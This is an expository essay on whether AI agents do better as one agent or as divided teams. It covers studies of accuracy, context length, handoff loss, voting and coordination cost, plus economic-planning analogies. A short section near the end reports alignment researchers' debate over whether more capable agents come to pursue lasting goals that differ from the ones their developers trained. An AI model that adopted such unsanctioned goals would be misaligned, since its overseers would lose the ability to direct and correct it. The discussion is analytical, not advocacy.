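There is an argument for using one agent that resembles the earlier argument for a joint plan. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, compare an agent that can read the full context, *C*, with one that receives only messages, *M*, based on *C*. The first agent could always write the same messages itself and then do whatever the second would have done. If both use what they have as well as possible, the first cannot make more errors:

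*P*(error given *C*) ≤ *P*(error given *M*).

This follows from the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory that processing data cannot increase the information they contain about something else.

The proof assumes that the agent uses its context perfectly, which is like assuming that planning takes no computation. A real model may overlook a detail in a long context, just as an agent with limited computation may make a poor joint plan. The proof also covers only messages drawn from the shared context *C*. An agent that runs its own web searches can learn things that *C* did not contain.

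Tran and Kiela tested four models on questions that require finding several facts in turn, such as when a film director's home town got its first university. They gave every arrangement the same maximum number of thinking tokens, which make up the text a model writes while working out its answer. In their main type of team, one agent splits the question into steps, a series of agents work through them, and a last agent writes the answer. In another type, two agents answer separately and criticise each other's answers. The table gives average accuracy across the models and two sets of questions.

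| Maximum thinking tokens | Single agent | Agents working in sequence | Agents in debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 36.4% | 37.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 37.9% | 38.8% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 38.7% | 42.0% |

The single agent had the highest average except at 100 tokens, which is too few for much reasoning, but its lead over debating agents almost disappeared at 10,000 tokens. Debating agents sometimes did better. With Gemini 2.5 Pro and 5,000 tokens, they answered 47.0% of the harder questions correctly, compared with 41.9% for the single agent.

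The agents could stop before reaching their token limit. With a limit of 1,000, a single Gemini 2.5 Flash agent typically wrote fewer than 300 tokens, about half as many as the agents working in sequence. The single agent still did better, correctly answering 124 questions that the sequence got wrong, compared with 72 that only the sequence got right. The agents in sequence considered about twice as many people, places and other candidates, which sometimes turned up an answer the single agent had missed, but they also drifted away from the question. In 23 cases they mentioned the right answer while working but did not give it as their final answer.

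Tran and Kiela then damaged the context to see whether the single agent would lose its lead. It stayed ahead when they replaced 30% of the tokens with random ones, but at 70% the sequence of agents did clearly better. Masking tokens had a similar effect. When they deleted tokens or added irrelevant sentences, the single agent was still ahead at the highest level of damage. Its advantage depends on how well it can use its context. Random damage only roughly approximates the long history that an agent builds up as it works.

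### Tasks that divide well and badly

A much larger comparison found both big gains and big losses from dividing the work. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tested 260 combinations of model, task set and arrangement. They used nine models, six sets of tasks and five arrangements:

- A single agent does everything.
- Independent agents work without contact, and a final step joins their results without checking them.
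- A coordinator assigns the work, checks it and combines the results.
- Agents discuss the task with one another in rounds.
- A hybrid team has a coordinator and some direct contact between agents.

All five had the same tools, instructions and computing budget. On financial analysis, single agents succeeded 34.9% of the time and teams with a coordinator 63.1%, a relative gain of 80.8%. On planning tasks in the game Minecraft, single agents succeeded 56.8% of the time and independent agents 17.0%, a relative loss of 70.0%. The best kind of team succeeded on 34.6% of the Minecraft tasks. Averaged over all six task sets, teams did 0.3% worse than single agents.

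These results fit the earlier estimates about coupling. In the financial tasks, one agent could study regulatory news while another read company filings and a third looked at the effects on operations. In Minecraft, each action depended on the one before.

The Minecraft tasks also involved little work to divide. To make a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, put the stone in place and crafted the wall in three turns. A team with a coordinator had one agent research the recipe, another check supplies that everyone could already see, and a third craft the wall. Part of the loss therefore comes from dividing a job that was too small, and might not occur in a long task with equally strong coupling.

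Kim and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to their results. In this model, adding agents helps when a single agent does badly and hurts when a single agent already succeeds more than about 45% of the time. A capable agent leaves less room for improvement, but coordinating a team still takes tokens. The rule correctly predicted the effect of adding agents in 15 of 16 combinations of language model and task set, covering software engineering and work in a computer terminal. But each arrangement of agents had only 20 tasks per combination, so a measured success rate could easily be off by 20 percentage points.

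The threshold also has exceptions. On office tasks, single agents succeeded 62.9% of the time, and agents that discussed their work succeeded 66.4% of the time. On terminal tasks, single agents succeeded only 34.4% of the time, and adding a coordinator reduced this to 27.8%. The part of the statistical model that produces the threshold was no longer clearly significant after Kim and colleagues allowed for having only six task sets. The journal version, *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (2026), calls the threshold a practical rule rather than a universal principle.

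They also estimate that errors were amplified by a factor of 17.2 in independent teams and 4.4 in teams with a coordinator. These factors come from the agents' logs and measure the extra work that coordination failures caused, not the increase in failed tasks, which was much smaller. Independent teams failed 63% of the time and single agents 53%, a ratio of about 1.2, while teams with a coordinator failed about as often as single agents.

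The statistical model explained 37.3% of the variation in success on results held back for testing (*R*² = 0.373). A simpler version that used only the language model's general ability, the number of tools and the number of agents explained 36.0%, so the detailed measures of coordination added little. The full model was better at ranking arrangements than at predicting success rates. It picked the best of the five arrangements for 87% of the held-back combinations, compared with 20% for a random guess.

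### Context load and handoff loss

Longer contexts and more frequent handoffs can both cause errors, and the balance between them may explain why the studies disagree. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (Anchan and Sen, 2026) models a task as a chain of *L* steps that must all succeed. A single agent keeps everything in its context. A divided system periodically starts a new agent with the original instructions and a summary of the work so far.

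If a step fails with probability *ε*, Anchan and Sen measure its risk as *g* = −ln(1 − *ε*), which is close to *ε* when *ε* is small. These risks add up along the chain, so a total risk of *G* gives a success probability of *e*^(−*G*). In the simplest version, the risk of a step rises in a straight line with the number of tokens in the context. Four quantities then determine which system does better:

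- *λ* is the increase in risk for each extra token in the context.
- *k* is the number of tokens that each step adds.
- *s* is the length of the summary in tokens.
- *h* is the handoff loss, the risk that each summary adds by leaving out or distorting something.

Suppose each agent does only one step. At step *t*, a single agent's context is longer than a new agent's by *k*(*t* − 1) − *s* tokens, which increases its risk by *λ* times that amount. The divided system instead pays *h* at each of its *L* − 1 handoffs. Adding up both sides shows that dividing the work is better when

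*L* > 2(*h* + *λs*)/(*λk*).

In Anchan and Sen's example, an agent checks a ledger one transaction at a time. The instructions take 1,000 tokens, each transaction adds 400, and a summary takes 300. The risk starts at 0.002 for an empty context and rises by 0.005 for every 1,000 tokens, and each handoff adds 0.02. The formula gives a break-even point of 21.5 transactions, so one agent is better for up to 21 transactions, and a new agent for each transaction is better from 22 onwards.

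Handing off after every transaction is not the best division, however. With *m* steps per agent in a long task, handoffs add about *h*/*m* to the average risk of a step and the growing context adds about *λkm*/2. The total is lowest when

*m* = √(2*h*/(*λk*)),

which is about 4.5 in the ledger example. The formula has the same form as the one for how often to review a plan, because in both cases the agent has to balance a fixed cost against one that grows with time.

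The table applies the model's formulas to the example and gives the chance of getting every transaction right.

| Transactions | Single agent | New agent every transaction | New agent every five transactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 84% | 75% | 85% |
| 20 | 57% | 56% | 71% |
| 50 | 5.5% | 22% | 41% |
| 100 | less than 0.01% | 5% | 16% |

Dividing a ledger of ten transactions is already worthwhile when each agent handles five. An agent that tested only the smallest possible pieces could wrongly conclude that it should not divide the work at all.

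If a longer context does no harm, *λ* is zero, and handoffs can only make things worse. This agrees with Tran and Kiela's result for an agent that uses its context perfectly. More capable models may have a smaller *λ*, which would make a single agent the better choice for longer tasks.

How much harm a longer context does depends on what counts as a failure. In a trial run, Anchan and Sen gave a small model arithmetic problems preceded by up to 63,000 tokens of irrelevant text. The model got 5.5% of the answers wrong in the shortest context and 6.0% in the longest, but the share of replies missing the answer line requested at the start rose from 0% to 25.5%. A program that needed that line would reject about a quarter of the replies in the longest context, even though a person reading them would notice little decline.

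The results also depend on who divides the task. Anchan and Sen cite a study by Jwalapuram and colleagues in which models had to work through investors' transactions alongside long price tables. When experts divided the task so that each investor had separate agents, GPT-5 scored 96.5, compared with 57.0 for combining several answers from a single agent, and the cost rose from $478 to $555. Automatic methods of dividing the work gained at most 6.6 points and cost roughly two to five times as much as the single-agent method. The experts' division raised GPT-4o's score only from 22.1 to 22.6. Anchan and Sen suggest that a new context cannot fix a model that already fails often in a short one.

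### The ledger experiment

Anchan and Sen tested their model on real ledgers with gpt-oss-20b, a small language model from OpenAI. The agent had to keep a running balance through deposits, withdrawals and fees. It also had to release held amounts and reverse earlier transactions, which were identified only by number and had occurred three to twelve steps before. One system used a single growing conversation, while the other started a new agent every five transactions, with a note giving the balance, any open holds and the last twelve transactions.

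They first measured how failures rose with context length. The single agent got 2.7% of steps wrong when its context was shorter than 2,000 tokens, and 71% when it was longer than 36,000. They measured the handoff loss on a separate set of ledgers by having the model do the same five transactions twice, once with the full history and once with only a note. From these measurements, they calculated that dividing the work would be worthwhile at depths of ten transactions or more.

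They then compared both systems on 100 ledgers at each of three lengths. The table shows the predicted and observed shares of error-free ledgers. It excludes percentage fees because a fee calculated correctly from a wrong balance still counts as wrong.

| Transactions | Single agent, predicted | Single agent, observed | Divided system, predicted | Divided system, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 46% | 50% | 61% | 69% |
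| 50 | 1% | 6% | 27% | 24% |
| 100 | 0% | 0% | 7% | 11% |

The divided system did better at all three lengths, as predicted, and every predicted rate was within nine percentage points of the observed one. The divided system also got the final balance exactly right more often, by 64% to 49% at 20 transactions, 18% to 4% at 50, and 10% to 0% at 100.

The experiment did not test the predicted crossover at ten transactions, because the shortest ledgers had 20. Nobody has shown that a single agent would do better on ledgers with fewer than ten. The estimate of ten is uncertain, with a plausible range from 6 to 27, so even the ledgers with 20 transactions may not have been past the crossover. The handoff loss was about 0.036, but the data are consistent with no loss or with one five times as large.

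Anchan and Sen chose how to analyse the data only after all the runs had finished. Their predictions did not use results from the divided system, but they were not made in advance. The experiment also covered only one model and one kind of task.

On ledgers with 20 transactions, the divided system wrote about twice as many tokens as the single agent, mostly in notes. With 100 transactions, both wrote about 10,000 tokens per ledger, but the single agent read 2 million tokens and the divided system read 200,000, because the single agent reread its whole history at every step. When the work is long, keeping everything in one context can therefore take more computation than passing notes.

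Ledgers suit handoffs well. Each step depends on earlier ones, but a short note can hold nearly everything the next agent needs. The biologist could likewise write a one-page note about the parent's medicines for a new carer, but might find it much harder to write down everything a new technician should know about a delicate experiment.

### A million steps without an error

When a handoff loses no information, an agent can divide even an extremely long task into single steps. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) uses the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the puzzle takes at least 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. In an earlier test, leading models working alone usually succeeded with up to five or six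 disks, but with more disks their success rate fell to zero.

Meyerson and colleagues gave each move to a new agent.

1. The agent receives the general strategy, the position of every disk and the previous move.
2. It gives the next move and the position that results.
3. Other copies of the model answer the same question, until one answer is three votes ahead.
4. The system throws away answers that are very long or badly formatted, because these are more often wrong.
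5. The winning position goes to the next agent.

The system solved the puzzle without a single error, using the small and inexpensive model GPT-4.1 mini.

Voting makes this possible. Without it, a model that gets one move in 1,000 wrong would make about 1,000 errors in a million moves. If an answer must lead by three votes to be accepted, the probability that a wrong one wins is about (0.001/0.999)³, or one in a billion, even if all the wrong votes go to the same answer. The chance of any error in the million moves is then about 0.1%.

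This calculation assumes that the copies make mistakes independently. Most mistakes were independent, but the model repeatedly got some moves wrong, and one move took 18 rounds to settle. Discarding suspicious answers reduced these shared mistakes.

Longer pieces of work would have made voting much less efficient, because two answers agree only if all their moves are the same. If the model gets 99% of moves right, pieces of 100 moves take about 2.7 times as much computation as single moves, and pieces of 1,000 moves take about 23,000 times as much.

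The handoffs also had to be almost perfect. In Anchan and Sen's model, a loss of one in a million at each handoff would leave at most a 35% chance of finishing the puzzle without an error. Meyerson and colleagues avoided such losses by passing on the exact position of the disks, which is all an agent needs, but most work can't be described so briefly and completely.

The agents were also given the strategy in their instructions, so the experiment shows how reliably separate agents can carry out one plan, not whether they could have found it. It suggests that a system can plan a whole task and still give each agent only the information for its own step. For example, if the biologist made a joint timetable for the year, a separate agent could order the laboratory's supplies each month without seeing the rest of the timetable.

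### Coordination overhead in agent teams

Adding agents to a team increases communication, often faster than it increases useful work. In Kim and colleagues' study, a single agent averaged 7.2 turns per task, a team with a coordinator 27.7, and a hybrid team 44.3. They call the extra turns coordination overhead, which ranged from 58% for independent agents to 515% for hybrid teams. They estimate that doubling a team's size multiplies its turns by about 3.3, and that a team of ten would take 157 turns. With a budget of 4,800 tokens per task, the single agent can use about 670 tokens per turn, but a team of ten would have about 30.

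Single agents and hybrid teams had nearly the same average success, 46.6% and 45.2%, but the single agents achieved five times as much success per token. The hybrid teams must therefore have used almost five times as many tokens, even though the budgets were equal.

Adding agents can look efficient if a study reports only the average tokens per agent. In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, Wu, Liang and Hu (2026) had teams of 1 to 32 agents write web applications. Tokens per agent were lowest with about eight agents, but total tokens kept rising as the teams grew, so a smaller team would have used less computation overall. Wu and colleagues did not compare the quality of the applications across team sizes, so the results do not show that eight agents are best.

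Wu and colleagues also count the possible lines of communication. If every agent can write to every other, a team of *n* has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 lines, or 28 for eight agents and 496 for 32. If the agents write only to a coordinator, a team of 32 needs 31 lines. In a test on five applications, a team organised mainly this way completed 85.7% of the required functions, compared with 82.0% for the coding agent Claude Code. Both used about the same number of tokens, but the team took 34% longer.

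In *Scaling LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems*, Sander, Pan and colleagues (2026) measured accuracy as well as tokens on terminal tasks. With GPT-5 mini, one agent solved 29.6% of tasks, three solved 34.1%, five solved 34.8% and seven solved 31.5%. The three agents wrote about twice as many tokens as the single agent, and the seven wrote about four times as many. The largest improvement came from adding one agent to test the work and another to summarise it, so checking may have helped more than dividing the work. A single agent with twice the tokens might also have done better. The team of seven often ran out of time, which explains much of its lower score.

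With the weaker GPT-5 nano, success stayed at about 10% for every team size. Adding agents can also lower performance when they have to cooperate closely. Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026) describes a test in which two coding models did worse together than one did alone.

### Several unrelated tasks in one agent

Very few studies give one agent several separate goals, but Anchan and Sen's model predicts how an agent would do on tasks that do not affect one another. Suppose an agent has to check five unrelated ledgers of ten transactions each. With the figures from their example, the model gives it a 5.5% chance of getting all 50 transactions right in one continuous context, and a 41% chance if it starts a new context for each ledger. The agent loses nothing by starting again, because no ledger depends on another.

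Anchan and Sen point out that a single agent can also get this benefit, since it does as well as a team if it clears its context between tasks. The benefit comes from keeping the contexts separate, however many agents there are.

The closest experiment is in *CORPGEN* (2026), which simulates office work with many tasks in progress at once. It compares three kinds of agent at 12 tasks and at 46.

| Agent | Completed with 12 tasks | Completed with 46 tasks |
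|---|---|---|
| UFO2 | 8.3% | 4.3% |
| computer-use-preview | 16.7% | 8.7% |
| Hierarchical agent | 25.0% | 14.1% |

*CORPGEN* gives several reasons for the decline. The agent has to keep notes on every unfinished task, and these fill its context until it has to shorten or drop some. It also mixes up details. For example, an agent working on a sales report and an engineering report may change the wrong spreadsheet when someone asks it to update "the" spreadsheet. The mistake then becomes part of the record that it uses for later decisions.

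The percentages represent very few completed tasks, about one, two and three out of 12, and two, four and six or seven out of 46. The agents with more tasks therefore completed about twice as many in total, even though they failed at a larger share. Their lower rates could partly reflect having less time for each task, so the rates do not measure how much harm sharing a context did.

*Context as a Resource* (2026) proposes an arrangement between the extremes for personal assistants. The user has one continuous conversation, but the system keeps a separate context for each task and sends every new message to the matching context. All the contexts use the same model, so when the assistant returns to a task, the system can reopen its context exactly as it was and avoid losing information in a handoff summary.

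Keeping tasks in separate contexts does not by itself pass information between them. If the biologist's assistant separated the laboratory from the parent's care in this way, it could remember every detail of both and still book an experiment for the week when no carer is available. The assistant would need some link between the two, such as a shared calendar, a rule or a joint plan.

An experiment could measure the effect of these links by giving agents two versions of the same set of tasks, one where the tasks are unrelated and one where they share a budget, a deadline or a piece of information. The researchers would run both versions with one context for everything, with separate contexts, and with separate contexts plus a shared page of notes. With unrelated tasks, the difference in performance between one context and separate ones would measure the harm from a longer context. If linking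 the tasks improved the single context's performance relative to separate contexts, the size of that improvement would be an estimate of the integration gain.

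## Work out how more compute and memory change the answer

The estimates so far are for an agent with fixed computing power. A person's computing power changes little over a lifetime, but developers can give a program far more from one year to the next. If more computing power always favoured joint plans, an agent that is better off with separate goals today should expect to merge them later.

### Why growth seems to favour one plan

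A joint plan is worthwhile when the integration gain exceeds the extra time spent on search and upkeep, and faster computation shortens both. Suppose a program takes over the biologist's joint planning and then becomes a thousand times faster. The extra search shrinks from 30 hours to under two minutes, and a year's extra upkeep from 52 hours to about three minutes. The gain stays at 120 hours because the laboratory and the sibling's calendar haven't changed. The net saving in the first year therefore rises from 38 hours to nearly 120.

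More memory helps in the same way. If the program has room for the details of all five activities, it no longer has to leave out the four weakest links, which account for 27 of the 120 hours.

But a faster program can't shorten all of the upkeep. If half of the 52 hours is spent phoning the sibling and waiting for the builders to reply, those 26 hours would remain. Faster computation also improves the separate plans. In Toptal and colleagues' comparison of production plans, more careful separate planning achieved about half of the apparent gain from integration. If the same happened here, the gain would fall to 60 hours and the net saving to 34, slightly less than before the program became faster.

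### How far a thousandfold increase reaches

Suppose an agent runs four activities side by side and has three options in each at every step. To look *T* steps ahead in one activity, a separate planner examines 3ᵀ sequences, so four of them examine 4 × 3ᵀ. An exhaustive joint planner has 3⁴ = 81 combinations at every step and examines 81ᵀ sequences. If each further step multiplies the work by *b*, a thousandfold increase in compute adds

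log 1,000 / log *b*

steps. That is about 6.3 steps for each separate plan and 1.6 for the joint plan.

| Sequences the agent can examine | Steps ahead with separate plans | Steps ahead with a joint plan |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 11 | 3 |
| 1 billion | 17 | 4 |
| 1 trillion | 23 | 6 |
| 1,000 trillion | 30 | 7 |

The separate planners' lead grows from eight steps to 23. Whether this matters depends on how far ahead the agent needs to look. If only the next twelve steps affect the outcome, the separate planners run out of sequences to examine after about 2.1 million, and more compute cannot improve their plans. The joint planner can keep improving until it has examined all 81¹², or about 8 × 10²², sequences. With a fixed horizon and a fixed set of activities, enough compute therefore lets the joint planner catch up, and the dominance argument then applies in full.

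The complete joint search needs about 4 × 10¹⁶ times as much computation as the separate searches, or 55 doublings, and would take 2.5 billion years at a million sequences a second. An incomplete joint search could do better than the separate plans much sooner, since it only has to find a plan whose advantage outweighs the extra resources the search uses.

The joint planner may never catch up if the agent takes on more activities as its compute grows. Adding a fifth activity increases the separate planners' work by a quarter, but it multiplies the joint planner's work by 3¹² = 531,441. If the agent adds one activity each time its compute grows a thousandfold, the work needed to complete the joint search grows about 531 times as much as the compute with each addition.

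Simon's account of aspiration levels gives a reason to expect such growth, since an agent that easily meets its goals is likely to adopt new ones. People also tend to give more work to an assistant that performs well. But a program that runs one warehouse may have the same activities after an upgrade.

A more able agent may also notice more options in the activities it already has. With six options per step instead of three, separate twelve-step searches take 4,096 times as long, while the joint search takes about 280 trillion times as long.

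### Sparse links and learned shortcuts

A joint planner can avoid most of this work if few of the activities affect one another. For example, if the four activities form a chain, in which each affects only its neighbours, the planner can work along the chain.

1. For every plan in the second activity, find the best plan for the first and store the result.
2. For every plan in the third activity, find the best plan for the second, using the stored results.
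3. Do the same for the fourth activity, and then choose the best combination.

This takes about 3 × 9ᵀ comparisons. For twelve steps, a program that makes a million comparisons a second takes ten days instead of 2.5 billion years, and one a thousand times faster takes 14 minutes. A thousandfold increase in compute now adds about three steps to the joint plan. A fifth activity at the end of the chain adds only a third more comparisons, in line with Brafman and Domshlak's bound for loosely coupled activities.

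A growing agent can therefore keep a joint plan if each new activity is linked to only a few of the old ones. This condition fails if all the activities share a budget or calendar, although a shared price may be enough to handle a budget.

Learned shortcuts also slow the growth of the search. If experience lets a joint planner discard all but four of the 81 combinations at each step, a twelve-step search takes about 17 million sequences, and a thousandfold increase in compute adds five steps. But if separate planners also learn, and each can discard one of its three options, the same increase adds ten steps to their plans.

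The joint planner also has more to learn, because it has to judge 81 combinations at each step, while the separate planners judge twelve options in total. Laroche and colleagues found separate values easier to learn from few examples, and combinations that the agent has rarely tried pose a similar problem. A shortcut may also discard the best combination, and more compute will not then recover it.

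### More memory and better handoffs

With more usable memory, a language-model agent makes fewer errors when its context is long. Anchan and Sen predict that each such improvement will let a single agent outperform a series of agents on longer tasks. In their ledger example, starting a new agent for every transaction becomes worthwhile at 22 transactions. That crossover depends mainly on the ratio of the loss at each handoff to the harm from the context each step adds, so it moves as follows.

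| Added risk per 1,000 tokens of context | Added risk per handoff | New agents do better from |
|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.02 | 22 transactions |
| 0.0025 | 0.02 | 42 transactions |
| 0.005 | 0.01 | 12 transactions |
| 0.0025 | 0.01 | 22 transactions |

If the harm from context falls by half, the crossover moves from 22 transactions to 42. If the handoff loss also falls by half, the crossover returns to 22. Progress may well reduce both, because a model that makes better use of a long context may also write better summaries of it. Both arrangements then become more reliable, and neither gains an advantage. In the example, the chance of getting 22 transactions right rises from 52% to 70% with a single agent, and by about the same amount with a new agent for each transaction.

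Tasks may also grow faster than the crossover. If the crossover moves from 22 to 42 while the typical ledger grows from 20 transactions to 60, dividing the work becomes the better choice even though the model handles long contexts better than before.

More memory helps less if the agent fills it. Anchan and Sen fitted an error curve to their trial run with irrelevant text. The curve starts to rise near 27,000 tokens, though the data do not locate that point precisely. If the handoff loss is 0.02, as they assumed, dividing the work would be better from step 103 if each step added 400 tokens, but from step 20 if each added 2,000. By their approximation, doubling the length at which errors start to rise would move the crossover from step 103 to about step 183. An agent that also added five times as many tokens at each step would lose all of that benefit.

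The harm from a longer context might also level off instead of rising indefinitely, and a single agent could then stay ahead at any length. Anchan and Sen prove that the single agent does stay ahead if the total extra risk that a fresh context would ever avoid is no greater than the loss from one handoff.

### What the debate on economic planning adds

Economists have argued for a century about whether one planner could run a whole economy. Some of their objections to central planning are about computation and apply equally to a single agent. Others assume that knowledge or property is divided among many people.

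The socialist economist Oskar Lange took the most optimistic view of computers. In the 1930s, he proposed that planners find prices by trial and error, as a coordinator finds a shared price. In *The Computer and the Market*, Lange (1967) wrote that a computer could now solve the equations for these prices in less than a second, and described the market as a computing device from before the electronic age. He conceded that computers have limited capacity and that some economic problems might be too large for any of them.

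The statistician Cosma Shalizi (2012), in *In Soviet Union, Optimization Problem Solves You*, estimated how soon a planner would reach that limit. The estimate uses linear programming, which maximises a weighted total when all the limits are linear, meaning that making twice as much of something uses twice the resources. With the methods Shalizi describes, the time needed grows roughly as *n*^3.5 for *n* variables, so a thousand times as many variables take about 30 billion times as long.

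The Soviet economy of 1983 had about 12 million distinct products. Shalizi generously assumes that a computer can solve a problem with that many variables in one second. But a coat in Smolensk is no use to someone in Moscow, so a planner has to treat the same product in different places as different variables. With only a thousand places, the calculation would take about a thousand years.

*Solving Linear Programs in the Current Matrix Multiplication Time* (Cohen, Lee and Song, 2018) later gave a better algorithm, whose running time grows roughly as *n*^2.37. With a thousand times as many variables, it would take about 13 million times as long, which would cut Shalizi's thousand years to 150 days. These formulas leave out constant factors, so a real program could take much longer.

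Even with the newer method, an agent with a thousand times as much compute can include only about 18 times as many variables in one plan. It could instead use that compute to solve a thousand times as many separate problems of the original size. If the agent's activities grow in proportion to its compute, the largest plan it can make covers a shrinking share of them.

Shalizi expects more compute to let planners account for more of the links between problems, which suggests fewer and larger plans, though not necessarily a single plan. The follow-up, *The Impossible Takes a Little Longer* (2012), says that the difficulty is one of scale, not principle, and that dividing a large problem into weakly linked parts is itself a hard computation.

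Settling for less than the best plan may save little computation, because running time in Shalizi's formula grows only with the logarithm of the accuracy required. Shalizi suspects that satisficing is no easier than optimizing, because a planner could reach a nearly optimal plan by repeatedly finding a satisfactory one and raising the standard. Fixed costs make the problem harder still. A flight costs much the same whether it is full or nearly empty, and no general method handles such cases efficiently. All of these limits would apply to a single agent with as many variables.

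#### Prices inside one mind

Mises had raised a different objection in 1920, in *Economic Calculation in the Socialist Commonwealth*. An isolated farmer can compare grazing with hunting directly, and a parent who supervises a household can follow everything it makes from start to finish. But someone choosing between damming a river and extending a coal mine faces long chains of intermediate products and needs a common unit to compare them. Mises thought only exchange between owners could supply this unit, in the form of money prices.

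A single agent also needs a way to value intermediate results, such as a batch of cultures that will be useful only after several more steps. Because it has one set of ends, it can calculate what each resource adds to them without needing rival owners. For example, it can use a Lagrange multiplier to value an extra hour of the biologist's time.

Hayek (1945) made nearly the same point in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*. Even a single mind that had all the data for a small economy would give each scarce resource a number that reflects its importance to the whole plan. With these numbers, it could respond to a small change by adjusting a few quantities instead of solving everything again. By this reasoning, a very capable agent would still use such numbers, or prices, inside a joint plan because they reduce the work of updating it.

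But present prices are a poor guide to large investments. Lange pointed out that an investment changes the conditions that determined the prices, so he recommended computing future shadow prices for long-term plans. A new machine, for example, could change the value of an hour in the biologist's laboratory for years. Extra compute may be most useful for planning a few such decisions jointly, while using prices for everyday ones.

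#### Dispersed knowledge and rival interests

Hayek's main objection to central planning was that no planner ever has all the data. Much useful knowledge concerns a particular time and place, such as which machine is idle today, and statistics leave it out because they group together things that differ in these details. The objection applies to a single agent only if its knowledge is split between separate places, which isn't true of the biologist, who knows about both the laboratory and the pension. A program with copies working in many separate contexts is closer to Hayek's case, even if every copy has the same goal.

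Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, argue that AI weakens Hayek's objection in two ways. It turns local know-how into data that a headquarters can use, and it increases how much the headquarters can process. In their model, a firm has *N* assets and its headquarters can coordinate *K* of them. Central ownership is sure to be better if

*c* > (*N*/*K*) × (1 + *α*(*N* + 1)/(*N* − 1)),

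where *c* is the factor by which coordination multiplies the return on a local manager's effort, and *α* is the share of that return the manager could get without the headquarters.

With ten assets, a capacity of five and an *α* of 0.2, coordination has to multiply the return by about 2.5. If capacity doubles to ten, the required factor falls to 1.24. But if the number of assets also doubles, to 20, it rises back to about 2.4. As in the horizon example, more capacity favours the centre only if the number of things to coordinate grows more slowly than capacity.

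The *α* term does not apply to a single agent. The formula includes it because managers work harder when they own assets they could use alone if negotiations with headquarters failed. Parts of one agent with a common goal do not need that motive. They also have no reason to misreport their resources to the planner, a problem Shalizi counts among the serious ones in a planned economy. Such problems could return if a designer rewarded each part separately.

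Communication delay still matters when an agent has more compute. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig note that landers and rovers on Mars must act on their own because signals from Earth take minutes to arrive. More compute cannot shorten that wait, and an agent that thinks a thousand times faster could do a thousand times as much thinking during it.

The economist Avi Goldfarb replies in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization* that AI could shift decisions away from the centre. Headquarters have know-how too, in marketing and supply chains for example, and AI could pass it on to local managers. AI could also let one person do the work of a whole department, and it may spread quickly to many people. The last two reasons concern competition between owners, but the first could also apply to a single agent. With enough memory, the agent could give each separate planner a copy of everything the others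 have learned, which would improve the separate plans without merging them.

### What alignment researchers expect

Some alignment researchers expect agents to behave more as if they want things as they become better at long projects. They argue that nobody can write out a complete plan for a long project in advance. A plan for a series of biological experiments, for example, would need a branch for every possible result, far too many to write out. The agent instead has to keep working out what to do next while heading for the same outcome, whatever gets in its way. The researchers describe such an agent as wanting that outcome, which may not be the one its developers trained it to pursue.

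This argument is about persistence, and an agent can be persistent about several goals. The biologist can return to the pension and to the parent's care after every setback and still plan them separately. If one project has too many branches to write out, five projects planned together have far more, so the premise also counts against a complete joint plan.

Critics reply that a system can carry out long projects without having lasting goals. A program could query a language model at each step for the action that would best achieve X, then take that action. If someone replaced X with Y in the next query, the program would pursue Y. A chess program plans many moves ahead but does nothing to stop someone tipping over the board. The critics see search as a tool that an agent can use for whatever goal it has at the moment, just as people can work on something for months without devoting their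 lives to it.

The other side answers that the whole system matters, not only the language model inside it. A program that prompts the model every minute for a year for ways to achieve X is pursuing X, even if the model would answer questions about Y just as readily. Developers also have a reason to let such programs deal with obstacles on their own, since waiting for a person slows the programs down.

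The critics' example shows that a capable model does not have to have an overall goal of its own. Whether the system has one depends on what the program around the model repeatedly prompts it to do. An assistant that handles coding, correspondence and purchases as separate requests might pursue each persistently without a plan that covers all three. If its developer asked it to run a company, the same model could end up following a single plan.

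Researchers also disagree about whether the specialised parts of an agent, often called subagents, will last. Those who expect them to last argue that a part for designing machines and a part for understanding people work better separately than as one general part. They also point to limited bandwidth. According to one hypothesis, people are slow to make unfamiliar decisions partly because different memory networks have to take turns sending information to the neurons that weigh the evidence. Computers can also bring only a limited amount of information together in one place.

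Others think that training could make the parts cohere, perhaps because the part with the most stable goals comes to dominate. More compute and memory could also lead to a central planner that holds the goal and gives the other parts tasks small enough to need little planning. That might be less efficient than giving the parts more independence, but the agent would pursue one goal more consistently.

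The bandwidth argument gives good reason to expect specialised parts, but such parts can still carry out a joint plan, as the departments of a firm do. They could also coordinate without one, for example through a proposed internal prediction market, in which the parts bet on which action will turn out well and so each passes on a price instead of everything it has learned. The coherence argument is no stronger as a case for one plan, since consistent trade-offs require only that all parts give the goals the same relative weights.

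Some goals may be too short-lived to be worth including in a joint plan. One researcher compares many human wants to businesses that open when they can make a profit and close without resistance when they can't. Another replies that such wants usually serve more lasting ones, such as money, status or providing for a family. If so, an agent could have a few lasting goals and make separate plans for the short-lived ones. Neither side has measured whether agents coordinate their activities more as they become more capable.

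### Ten thousand agents on one problem

A developer can also use extra compute to run more agents instead of a more capable one. Suppose 10,000 agents work on a single mathematical problem and find a computer-checked proof in 88 hours. That is 880,000 agent-hours, or about 100 years of continuous work for one agent.

Such a success would not show whether separate goals would have been better or worse, because the agents had only one goal. It also would not show how many agents were needed, unless the team were compared with a smaller one that had the same total compute.

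Extra agents can help even if they do not divide the problem. Anchan and Sen compare one agent with many copies of it that vote on an answer, giving both the same total thinking time. In one of their examples, a single attempt fails about 16% of the time, and longer thinking can reduce this only to 8%. A vote among enough copies does better than longer thinking if the correlation between the copies' failures is below about 0.5, assuming that any shared failure affects all the copies at once.

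Extra attempts help more when a proof checker tests the results than when agents vote on them, because one correct proof is enough. If each independent attempt had a one in 1,000 chance of success, 10,000 attempts would almost certainly include a success. But the extra attempts would add nothing if all the agents were missing the same idea.

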